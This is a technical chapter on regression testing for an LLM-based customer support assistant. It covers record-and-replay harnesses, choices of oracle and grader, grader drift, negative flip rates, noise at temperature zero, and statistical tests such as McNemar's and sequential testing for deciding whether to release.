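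A programmer who writes a mock has to guess what the real tool would return. Record-and-replay instead stores what each component returned in a real run. The tool Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an assistant at its boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. For each call, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version.

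In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output and no model or tool runs, so the replay tests only the code that connects the models and tools. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, while the rest return their recorded outputs.

In one of the six incidents in Chawla and Koul's benchmark, a user asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the model passed 1,000 to the trading tool as the number of shares, and the tool sold about $190,000 worth. The developers then added a limit on the value of a trade. To test the limit, Chronicle serves the model's mistaken request from the recording and runs the tool live. The test fails with the old tool, which makes the sale, and passes with the new one, which blocks it. If every boundary were served from the recording, the tool would never run, and the test would fail even after the repair.

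Cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents, and full replay produced identical results in 20 repetitions. This repeatability is unsurprising because simple deterministic programs stood in for the language models. The same people also created the incidents, repairs and tests. A more demanding check used 192 versions of the repaired tools, each with one small deliberate change to the code. Cut-point tests detected 51 of these changes, and tests that served everything from the recording detected none.

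The cut-point tests missed 141 changes. No test based on these recordings could have detected 110 of them, because they affected code that the recorded input never reached or made no difference to the decision on that input. The other 31 altered details that the tests ignored, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. A cut-point test is good evidence that one incident won't recur in the same form, but it doesn't test similar incidents with other inputs. A live tool that reads a clock or database can behave differently from one run to the next, and one that deletes files still needs a sandbox.

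To test a new prompt or model, the team has to run the model live and take the tools' results from the recording. This works as long as the new version makes the same calls as the old system. If the new version makes an extra call to a recorded tool, Chronicle stops with an error because it has no result to return.

A call with different arguments is more dangerous. Chronicle matches calls by name and sequence, so a candidate that looked up the wrong order could receive the recorded details of the right one, and the case might pass. The team needs a way to answer calls that nobody recorded, such as a sandbox or simulated tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried simulated tools with OpenAI's systems in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

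### Outcomes of actions the old system never took

These difficulties with conversations and tools are instances of a general problem, which is that a log records what happened after the old system's actions but not what would have happened after different ones. Researchers on recommender systems have studied a simple form of this problem, in which a system shows each visitor one of *K* items and records only whether the visitor clicked it.

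Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analyse a method called replay that works if the old system chose items at random. The evaluator goes through the log and asks what the new system would have shown each visitor. If the choice matches the item in the log, the evaluator keeps the event, and otherwise discards it. The estimated click rate is

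clicks in the matching events ÷ number of matching events.

Because the old choices were random, the matching events are a fair sample of what visitors would do under the new system. However, only about one event in *K* matches, and the rest are discarded.

Suppose the shop's help page shows each visitor one of four articles at random, and the log holds 1,000 visits. A new rule for choosing articles will pick the article the visitor was shown in about 250 of them. If 75 of those visitors clicked, the estimated click rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. A live test of the new rule on 1,000 visitors would halve that margin. With 20 articles to choose from, only about 50 visits would match.

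Yahoo's log was large enough to make up for the loss. The researchers had recorded about 40 million events over ten days in November 2009, and with about 20 articles available on the front page at a time, that was enough for roughly two million matches. The estimates came very close to the click rates of a system that served real visitors during the same days.

The method fails if the logged choices were not random. If the help page had always shown the refund article to visitors who came from an order page, the log would contain no evidence of how they respond to other articles. The only matching events would be those where the new rule agrees with the old one.

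The method can also mislead when the new system learns while it runs. A news article may be available for only a few hours, and its click rate falls over that time. A system that sees one visit in 20 has far fewer chances to learn about an article before it disappears. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this time acceleration and argues that it causes a large bias. A longer log doesn't help, because the additional visits concern different articles.

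For a support assistant, matching a candidate system's replies to logged ones rarely works, because two systems seldom write exactly the same reply to a long question. A regression suite instead uses an oracle to judge the new reply directly. A customer's thumbs-up in the log is evidence only about the old reply, so the harness shouldn't count it in the candidate's favor.

### Recorded traffic that does not react

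Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they replay recorded street scenes. In the simplest kind of replay, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, warns that such a simulation quickly diverges once the tested car departs from the recording. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this kind of replay despite the limitation because recorded paths are realistic and reproducible.

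Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether the surrounding traffic reacts to the tested car. They ran four driving models in reconstructed scenes, once with recorded traffic and once with simulated drivers who brake when something is in their way. With recorded traffic, 39% to 47% of the runs ended in a collision. In 195 of 656 runs, the tested car was in a collision that was not its fault. Nearly all of these were rear-end collisions, typically because the tested car slowed down and the recorded car behind it drove on. With reactive traffic, such collisions fell to nine. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

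A developer relying on the recorded traffic would therefore have greatly overestimated how often these models cause crashes, unless the scoring took fault into account. The four models ranked the same either way, although the differences between neighbouring models were too small to be sure of their order. Nobody has yet checked whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

The ranking may have survived because none of the four models had driven the recorded car, so the recorded traffic put all of them at a similar disadvantage. The support team's comparison is less even because the baseline, or an earlier version of it, wrote the assistant's half of the stored conversations. The customers' messages therefore fit the baseline's answers better than the candidate's. If the team replays whole conversations, a candidate can lose cases only because it asks sensible questions in a different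 order. Before the team counts such a loss as a regression, someone should check that the customer's messages still make sense as replies to what the candidate wrote.

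## Scoring the outputs and counting what got worse

After a replay, the harness holds 400 replies from the baseline and 400 from the candidate, and an oracle has to pass or fail each one. The choice of oracle determines which regressions the team can see. In the kettle case from 3 March, for example, an oracle that checks only the message would pass a candidate that wrote a perfect refund message but never called the payment tool.

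### Six kinds of oracle

The table runs from the strictest kind of oracle to the most flexible, using the kettle case as the example.

| Oracle | Example | Regressions it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply is identical to a stored one | The right words with no payment behind them | Any rewording |
| Programmed checks | The payment tool received the right order and €60 | Rudeness, invented policies, anything nobody wrote a check for | An acceptable alternative, such as store credit the customer asked for |
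| Properties of related inputs | A new customer name leaves the refund unchanged | The same mistake on both inputs | A change that should matter after all |
| Reference answer | The reply shares most of its words with a good one | One wrong number in a familiar sentence | A good reply in other words |
| Grader | A model compares the reply with a description of acceptable behaviour | Fluent claims that the grader can't verify | An overly literal reading of the description |
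| Person | A support manager reads the reply | Slips of attention, actions the text doesn't show | Personal taste, disagreement about the policy |

Exact match works best on the part of an output that has only one right form, such as an order number, but the harness first has to find that part. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, scored school mathematics problems by taking the number after a set marker, or the last number in the reply if the marker was missing. A new version that omits the marker and mentions another number after the right answer could fail such a test. They also excluded replies that hit the length limit, because scoring an unfinished reply as wrong would distort the count of regressions.

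Anthropic's developer documentation calls grading by code the fastest and most reliable method. For an assistant that cancels orders, hamel.dev suggests checking that it chose the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. Such checks catch serious faults with little effort, but they only catch faults that someone anticipated. A talk at the 2026 AI Engineer conference in Europe gave the example of a prompt edit meant to improve an assistant's tone that also makes it invent product features. Detecting the invented features requires an oracle that compares the reply with its source material.

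Comparing outputs with a reference answer can produce many false alarms. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries of dialogues with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference. The average score rose from 32.06 with Llama 1 to 32.28 with Llama 2, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Any drop counted, however small, so many of these were probably only changes in wording. ROUGE-1 can also miss serious errors, since the score would barely change if a reply wrongly promised €54 instead of €60.

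A grader can judge meaning, but different graders can reach different conclusions. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's replies before and after further training on human preferences. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, rated the new reply worse on 55.9% of prompts, GPT-4 Turbo on 39.9% and Llama 3 on 24.1%. Llama 3 and the reward model also disagreed on whether the update had helped overall, since Llama 3 preferred the new reply more often than the old one.

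Teams usually check graders against human judgment. Anthropic reports that Descript's product team writes the criteria, LLM graders apply them, and people periodically recalibrate the graders. A human reviewer needs to see the tool calls as well as the reply, and shouldn't know which version produced them.

Most cases need more than one oracle. In the kettle case, a programmed check can confirm that the refund was paid, and a grader can judge the explanation. Recording the two results separately lets the team see whether a new version has stopped paying refunds or still pays them but explains them badly.

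### Changing the grader changes the test

Replacing the grader changes the test, even if the cases and instructions stay the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* kept the grading prompts fixed and changed only the model. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human judges on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a simple prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt built around a list of questions.

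The same study examined why newer versions of Gemini Flash misjudged texts that older ones had judged correctly. Under the simple prompt, 31% of these errors came from giving too much weight to one detail and 14% from applying the criteria too strictly. Under the longer prompt, in 18% of the errors the model reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. These percentages are approximate because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions studied, sorted the errors, and the researchers checked only 50 by hand.

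Newer versions of a grading model are not consistently stricter or more lenient than older ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that score essays. The size and direction of the shift in scores varied, even within one provider's family of models.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new models score the same research proposals, and they recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. If all scores move by a similar amount, a team can convert old scores to the new scale. If the ranking changes, no conversion can work, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones. The team then has to rescore everything or keep the old grader. If the new grader no longer separates good proposals from bad, the team shouldn't use it. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, gave 93% of the proposals the same score,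 although its written comments still fitted each proposal.

GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and in 33% of cases the two disagreed about whether a proposal was above or below the cut-off. Converting the scores reduced the disagreement to 19%, which would still be far too high for a team that wants to know which individual cases got worse.

Rescoring a regression suite is simple because the harness has stored the baseline's replies. Suppose the support team switched to a stricter grader after the baseline's run, and the candidate passes 352 cases under the new grader instead of 364. The baseline's recorded score is 360, so the candidate appears to be eight cases worse. The team then runs the new grader on the baseline's 400 stored replies, and only 348 pass, so the candidate is still four ahead. A person reads the replies on which the two graders disagree to find out which grader is right.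 If the team keeps the new grader, it uses 348 as the baseline's score in later comparisons.

A provider may also change a grader without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of replies that people have already scored and having the current grader rescore them at intervals. The replies never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader.

Li tested the method on a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash. With 200 human-scored replies, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs, but with 50 replies, rescored less often, it detected the change in only four. The two models' average scores differed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they gave the same score to only 63% to 83% of the replies, depending on the criterion.

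*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with people when the material it judges changes. A fixed suite keeps the customers' messages constant, but a candidate may write replies unlike any that people used to check the grader, such as replies twice as long. For each new candidate, someone should therefore judge a sample of the replies and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

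### A fault in the harness

The harness can also give wrong results without crashing. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found such a fault in their own harness for V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model. Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model predicts how each video continues, and the harness labels the video with the smaller average prediction error as the possible one. The faulty harness had included padding zeros in that average.

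The TetraState method runs each test at four settings for how much of the video the model uses, and labels the test by how many of the four verdicts are right. A two-two split is inconclusive and doesn't count towards accuracy. Fixing the fault moved accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, or one more correct test out of 470. But 11 labels changed, five for the worse and six for the better. Eight of those 11 tests went from right at every setting to wrong at every setting, or the reverse.

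A second, deliberate revision changed how the harness used the earlier part of each video. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the number of correct tests fell from 228 to 226. It rose only because more tests became inconclusive and were excluded, which left 442 in the denominator. Of the 506 labels, 114 got worse and 100 improved. A support team could mislead itself in the same way by leaving out cases that time out, so it should report the number of scored cases next to every percentage.

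Guessing between two videos would be right about 50% of the time, so many of these changes may be one guess replacing another. Huo and colleagues also defined their check after seeing both revisions. But the model and the videos stayed the same, so the harness caused every change. They therefore treat the harness as part of the system under test and give each revision its own version identifier.

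As with an edited case, the support team can rescore the baseline's stored replies if a harness change affects only the scoring, but has to rerun the baseline if the change affects the model's input.

### The negative flip rate

A total score hides regressions because every repaired case cancels out a broken one. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, count the broken ones separately. For *N* cases, the negative flip rate is

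NFR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**(old answerᵢ = *y*ᵢ and new answerᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the right answer to case *i* and **1** equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classification network that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5% of the images with no change in accuracy.

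The support team's candidate has 14 negative flips. It also has 18 positive flips, which are cases the baseline got wrong and the candidate gets right.

| | Cases | Baseline right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 80 | 72 (90%) | 10 | 2 | 64 (80%) |
| Everything else | 320 | 288 (90%) | 4 | 16 | 300 (93.8%) |
| Whole suite | 400 | 360 (90%) | 14 | 18 | 364 (91%) |

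The negative flip rate is 14/400, or 3.5%, while overall accuracy rises by one point. On refunds the rate is 12.5%, ten times the rate elsewhere, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The team would not have seen this drop from overall accuracy alone. It still has to check whether a drop of eight cases could be due to chance.

Published rates don't all use the same denominator. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version got right, which would give 14/360, or 3.9%. Rates from systems with different accuracy are also hard to compare, since a weak baseline has few right answers to lose. Yan and colleagues therefore define a relative rate,

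NFR_rel = NFR / ((1 − ER_old) × ER_new),

where ER is the share of answers a version gets wrong. The denominator is the negative flip rate to expect if the two versions made their mistakes independently. For the support assistant it is 0.90 × 0.09, or about 32 cases in 400. The relative rate is 43%, so the candidate breaks fewer than half as many cases as an unrelated system of equal accuracy would.

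### An early case study with GPT-3.5

Ma and colleagues counted such flips in 2023, when developers had little evidence of what a provider's updates did to their prompts. They tested five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, as detectors of toxic text on two datasets, the 1,000 platform comments and the 174 GitHub threads. Every pairing of an older model with a newer one counted as a possible update, which made ten. They used four prompts:

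- a short instruction before the text;
- the same instruction after the text;
- a detailed explanation of what counts as toxic;
- the short instruction with two labelled examples.

Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and in most of those it fell by more than five points. The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction placed first, and rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the two examples. Developers who used the model's general name would have received this update without notice.

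Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% made at least one right prediction wrong, although one such error is easy to get with 174 or 1,000 inputs. In one case, accuracy on the comments rose by 7.7 points with the detailed prompt, and 1.8% of the predictions that had been right became wrong.

Most regressions (63.8%) occurred on inputs that got the same label in all 20 repeated runs, although inputs that regressed did get less consistent labels on average.

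These results led them to argue for scoring by slice, as Muse and colleagues do. If one prediction in ten regresses, requiring every case to keep passing would block nearly every update. A total score would let updates through but wouldn't show developers that most of the GitHub regressions were in toxic threads.

The refund figures support this argument, but a slice score is still an average. If the candidate had broken ten refund cases and repaired ten others, the slice would have stayed at 90%. Some cases also matter individually, such as the conversation in which an assistant promised a refund on a gift card, so it makes sense to add a short list of cases that must never fail to the slice scores.

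### Flips between newer models

The GPT-3.5 models are now old, but later updates have also produced flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the same way for each of several tasks. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy went from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, and 10.27% of the answers were negative flips. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy rose from 32.38% to 69.76%, and only 2.47% of the answers were negative flips, partly because Phi 1 had far fewer right answers that could turn wrong.

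Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that changes from one wrong answer to another matter, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. For example, the baseline might needlessly pass every gift-card question to a human colleague, while the candidate answers with an invented policy. Both versions fail these cases, so the flip count is zero, but customers are worse off. A team can catch this by recording how serious each failure is.

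Developers who train their own models can reduce flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to images the old one had classified correctly. This cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. A team that rents its model can't do this and has to find the flips by testing.

In 2026, Sheng and Lu examined six updates of small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points in all six, but flips remained. In five of them, the new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 short programming tasks that the old one had solved.

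They also tested whether flips occur on the questions where the old model was least confident. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence predicted flips fairly well in five of the six updates, scoring 0.74 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the sixth, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, the score was 0.30, so flips tended to occur on questions where the old model had been confident. On one set of programming tasks, the scores were 0.44 to 0.64, so confidence predicted flips poorly.

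In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. More than half the questions were too easy or too hard to show much change. Of the rest, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. Slice scores reveal losses such as Llama's in physics, which happened while its total score rose, and Qwen's in law between versions 2.5 and 3.

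Few measurements exist yet for the models of late 2026. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 as a judge of search results, 2.3% of the judgements went from right to wrong, compared with 28.0% for the much larger step from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Using repeated runs, Xu and Wu found significant drops on 5% to 8% of questions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The tasks and definitions differ too much to say whether flips are becoming rarer, but they clearly still happen as models improve.

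### Harmless flips and bad labels

One objection to counting flips is that many are harmless. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with each of three neural search models and identified the questions for which the new search no longer found a relevant passage. Only 15% to 21% of these losses turned a right answer into a wrong one.

In most of the other cases, the answer had already been wrong. Across the three search models, 79 of the losses were on questions the system had answered correctly with the old search, and 76 of those answers became wrong. A flip in one component may therefore be harmless only because the system was already giving a wrong answer. For the support assistant, it is better to count flips in the final reply and in the actions taken, and to use flips in the search results to find the cause.

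Bad labels are a more serious objection. Suppose eight of the 400 labels are wrong. In five of those cases, the baseline gave the same wrong answer as the label, and the candidate gives the right one. Then five of the 14 negative flips are really improvements. Errors in 2% of the labels hardly affect the total score but could account for more than a third of the negative flips.

Grader errors also add false flips. If a grader misjudges 5% of replies at random, and the old and new replies to a case are equally good or equally bad, the chance that it passes the old one and fails the new one is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. At that rate, 400 cases would produce an average of 19 false negative flips, more than the 14 the team observed. Real graders would usually produce fewer, because they tend to misjudge similar replies in the same way.

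Anthropic's documentation advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few hand-graded ones. This is good advice for estimating an average, because false passes and false failures partly cancel, but these errors add up in a count of negative flips.

Flips are still worth inspecting. Huo and colleagues treat a test that gets worse as a signal to inspect, not as proof of a fault. The candidate has 32 flips, which a reviewer could read in under three hours at five minutes each. The reviewer should check the 18 positive flips for label errors as strictly as the 14 negative ones, because excusing label errors only among the negative flips would always favour the candidate.

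Reading the flips together can also reveal a common cause. If all ten broken refund cases concern returns between day 25 and day 30, the candidate is probably applying the thirty-day window incorrectly, and one change may fix them all.

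## Telling a regression from noise and deciding on release

The support team's candidate broke 14 cases and repaired 18. On refunds alone, it broke 10 and repaired 2. Some of these flips could have appeared even if the assistant had not changed, because the same system can answer the same case differently from run to run. This is prediction noise. The results also depend on which cases the suite happens to include, since others would have been equally suitable. This is data noise.

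### Two kinds of noise in one score

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard result in probability, the law of total variance:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

If every case either passes or fails, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the system passes case *i* on any one run, this becomes

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² + (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),

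where *N* is the number of cases and *p̄* is the average of the *p*ᵢ. Data variance is large when some cases are much harder than others, and prediction variance is large when many cases could go either way. Dividing a variance by *N* and taking the square root gives a standard error, the typical size of the error it causes in the overall score.

Suppose the baseline always passes 340 of the 400 cases, always fails 20 and passes the other 40 half the time. Its average pass rate is 90%. The data variance is 0.065 and the prediction variance 0.025, so the standard errors are 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points. Two runs of this unchanged baseline would typically differ by four or five in total passes, and about ten cases would flip in each direction. The candidate's 14 losses and 18 gains are not far from what rerunning the baseline would produce.

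If the team only wants to know whether the candidate is worse on these exact 400 cases, data noise is irrelevant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the gap between two systems on a fixed set of items is a fact about those items. There is still prediction noise, which the team can address by running each case several times. Wang thinks such narrow questions are rare and gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. A regression suite is another example, because the team wants to know whether the assistant will again promise a refund on a gift card, whatever that case represents.

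A claim about all users has to allow for both kinds of noise. It also needs cases that are a random sample of what users ask, and in this suite only the 120 randomly picked conversations qualify.

The team can measure prediction noise by running the baseline several times and checking how often each case's result changes. Wang advises against estimating the noise from the spread of the total scores, because a few totals give an imprecise estimate. In Wang's example with 100 cases and five runs, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual cases.

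### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Many teams try to remove prediction noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) lists regression suites among the practices that wrongly assume this makes outputs repeatable.

The scores themselves can change with the number of requests in a server's batch, which affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digits. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may change too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, one prompt in a batch of eight identical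 copies produced an answer that departed from the original at the 58th token, while batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the original.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that a user's answer can vary even when the arithmetic is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, because the batch depends on how busy the server is. According to the same analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), this problem affects servers that run on ordinary processors as well as those with graphics chips.

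Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues measured this noise on 25,282 benchmark questions in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). When they ran the same command twice for a small Llama model, 1.31% of the scores flipped. Changing the chips or the serving software, which in theory should make no difference, flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of them, though average accuracy hardly changed.

The effect can be much larger for models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran such a model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. The variation almost disappeared when numbers were stored in 32 bits instead of 16.

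Zero is also the wrong temperature for the test if the live assistant runs at a higher one, because customers will receive a range of answers that the test never produces. Running each case several times at the live temperature is more informative.

Graders also add noise. Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, reports that one grader's scores at the rental company Airbnb drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real effects of a change are only 1% to 3%. More than half the replies from different candidates were identical, so Airbnb stores each score and reuses it when the same grader meets the same reply to the same input. An unchanged reply then can't produce a flip. The stored score may still be wrong, and Saberidokht would not ship a change based on a difference that reverses under another grader.

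### How small a loss 400 cases can reveal

A paired comparison, which compares two versions case by case, removes much of the data noise because the same cases tend to be hard for both. An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of cases. Wang shows how much pairing and averaging over repeated runs can reduce noise on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, for models that pass about half of them.

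| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The 11 points in the first row come from the formula for a standard error. One model's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 4 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, and multiplying that by the conventional cut-off of 1.96 gives 11 points. The combination in the last row works so well because, in the evaluations Wang studied, prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise left after pairing. Those evaluations had clear right and wrong answers, so the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise may be different for a support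 assistant's replies.

With enough runs, a team could detect a drop in pass rate from 61% to 60%, so it has to decide separately how large a drop matters.

Kotawala uses a standard formula for the number of cases that a paired comparison needs:

*N* = 7.85 *σ*²/*δ*².

Here *δ* is the difference to detect, and *σ*² is the variance of the case-by-case difference. For close versions, *σ*² is roughly the share of cases that flip. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Across 40 comparisons of open-weight models, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, with the middle half of the factors between 1.6 and 2.75. Even with pairing, the benchmarks were too small to detect any of the seven gaps of two points or less.

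In the support suite, 8% of the cases flipped. At that rate, the team can reliably detect a difference of about four points or more with 400 cases, and would need about 6,300 to confirm the one-point gain it observed. With the 80 refund cases, of which 15% flipped, it can reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) is the standard way to compare the passes and failures of two versions run on the same cases. It uses only the cases that one version passes and the other fails.

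| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 346 | 14 |
| Baseline wrong | 18 | 22 |

If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The 32 flips in the whole suite split 14 to 18. A fair coin tossed 32 times splits at least this unevenly about 60% of the time, so the *p*-value is about 0.6 and the overall gain could easily be luck.

On refunds, 10 of the 12 flips went against the candidate. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 coin tosses, 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 contain ten or more heads, which is 1.9%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 3.9%, or *p* = 0.039. Many software packages use an approximation based on (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts of flips. For refunds it would give 0.021, which is too low with so few flips, so the exact calculation is safer.

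A high *p*-value doesn't show that two versions are equally good. For the whole suite, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the result reasonably well, runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of 3.8.

Kübler and colleagues apply the test to compressed models, which take less memory and run faster but may be less accurate. Two compressed versions of the small Llama model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores. One was as accurate as the original, while the other had lost 0.8 points (*p* = 0.00002). A fixed limit on the number of flips would have passed or failed both. On a larger model, detecting a loss of 0.3 points took about 20,000 questions.

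Cases on which both versions agree don't affect the test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing those that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and dropped the ones whose result never changed. This almost halved the set but lost 11% to 14% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. That loss may be acceptable when screening dozens of compressed models, but a regression suite should keep the cases that didn't change between runs.

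### Five slices, five chances of a false alarm

The refund result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the team divides its suite into five slices, and testing all five at 0.05 would produce at least one false alarm up to 23% of the time even if none had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.01 here, and the refund result is not significant at that level. Kübler and colleagues prefer a one-sided test, which checks only for losses, but its p-value of 0.019 is still above 0.01.

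They also describe a test for a loss confined to one slice. It simulates every flip in each slice as a coin toss and finds how often the worst simulated slice looks as bad as the worst observed one. Pooling the flips from all slices is more sensitive when a change causes small losses everywhere. In the support suite, however, pooling would let gains in other slices mask the refund losses.

The candidate may still have regressed even if the drop isn't significant at the corrected threshold. With 80 cases and a threshold of 0.01, the test would miss a true ten-point drop on refund cases more than half the time. The drop is still a warning, but the team can't confirm or dismiss it from this run.

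### Following up the refund failures

The quickest next step is to rerun all 80 refund cases, perhaps five times on each version. Rerunning only the ten broken cases would favour the candidate, because some of them would pass by chance, while the cases it had already passed by chance would not be rechecked.

If the baseline passes a case in all five runs and the candidate fails it in all five, the candidate has got worse on that case, whatever the *p*-value for the slice. Two versions with the same probability of passing would produce those results with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

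Someone should also read the ten failures for a common cause, such as a misapplied thirty-day window. McNemar's test assumes that the flips are independent, so a common cause would make *p* = 0.039 look like stronger evidence about refunds in general than it is. Kotawala found that such grouping can matter a great deal. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, four of nine comparisons between neighbouring models had too few questions, and the count rose to six when the analysis allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject. A common fault is still worth fixing for the support team, even if the evidence about refunds in general stays unclear.

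Testing new refund cases would show how far the problem extends. The team should draw them at random from recent refund conversations, without favouring ones that resemble the failures. It can test them on their own at the 0.05 threshold, because this is a single comparison chosen in advance. If 15% of the new cases flip, a test on about 110 of them would detect a ten-point drop 80% of the time.

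### Repeated runs with an early stop

A team may want a separate pass rate for each of its most important cases. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) runs each test of an AI agent many times and allows three verdicts. The test passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is above a required level, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the required level is 85%, 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the test passes.

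Bhardwaj saves runs by using a sequential test, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each run, the test updates a score for how much better the results fit one pass rate than another, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, to the score, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. The test accepts the case when the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it when the score reaches 2.89. It would therefore accept a case that passed its first 20 runs and reject one that failed its first five.

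In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs on average, where a fixed plan used 100. But the agents passed every run, so the experiments measured how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails, not how well it detects one that has got worse. In the example above, the test would need about 54 runs on average for an agent whose true pass rate is 90%, which is still roughly half the fixed number.

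Bhardwaj also compares records of how the agent worked, such as its tool calls and the length of its answers. The comparison detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time when the pass rate had not moved. Such changes may be harmless, so they justify reading some replies but not blocking a release.

Stopping early is safe only with a test designed for it. A team that keeps adding cases and checking an ordinary *p*-value will eventually get a significant result by luck. Kotawala estimates that a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results needs about twice as many cases. Even 22 runs of all 400 cases would require generating and judging 8,800 replies, so the team would probably reserve this method for its most important cases.

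### From results to a release gate

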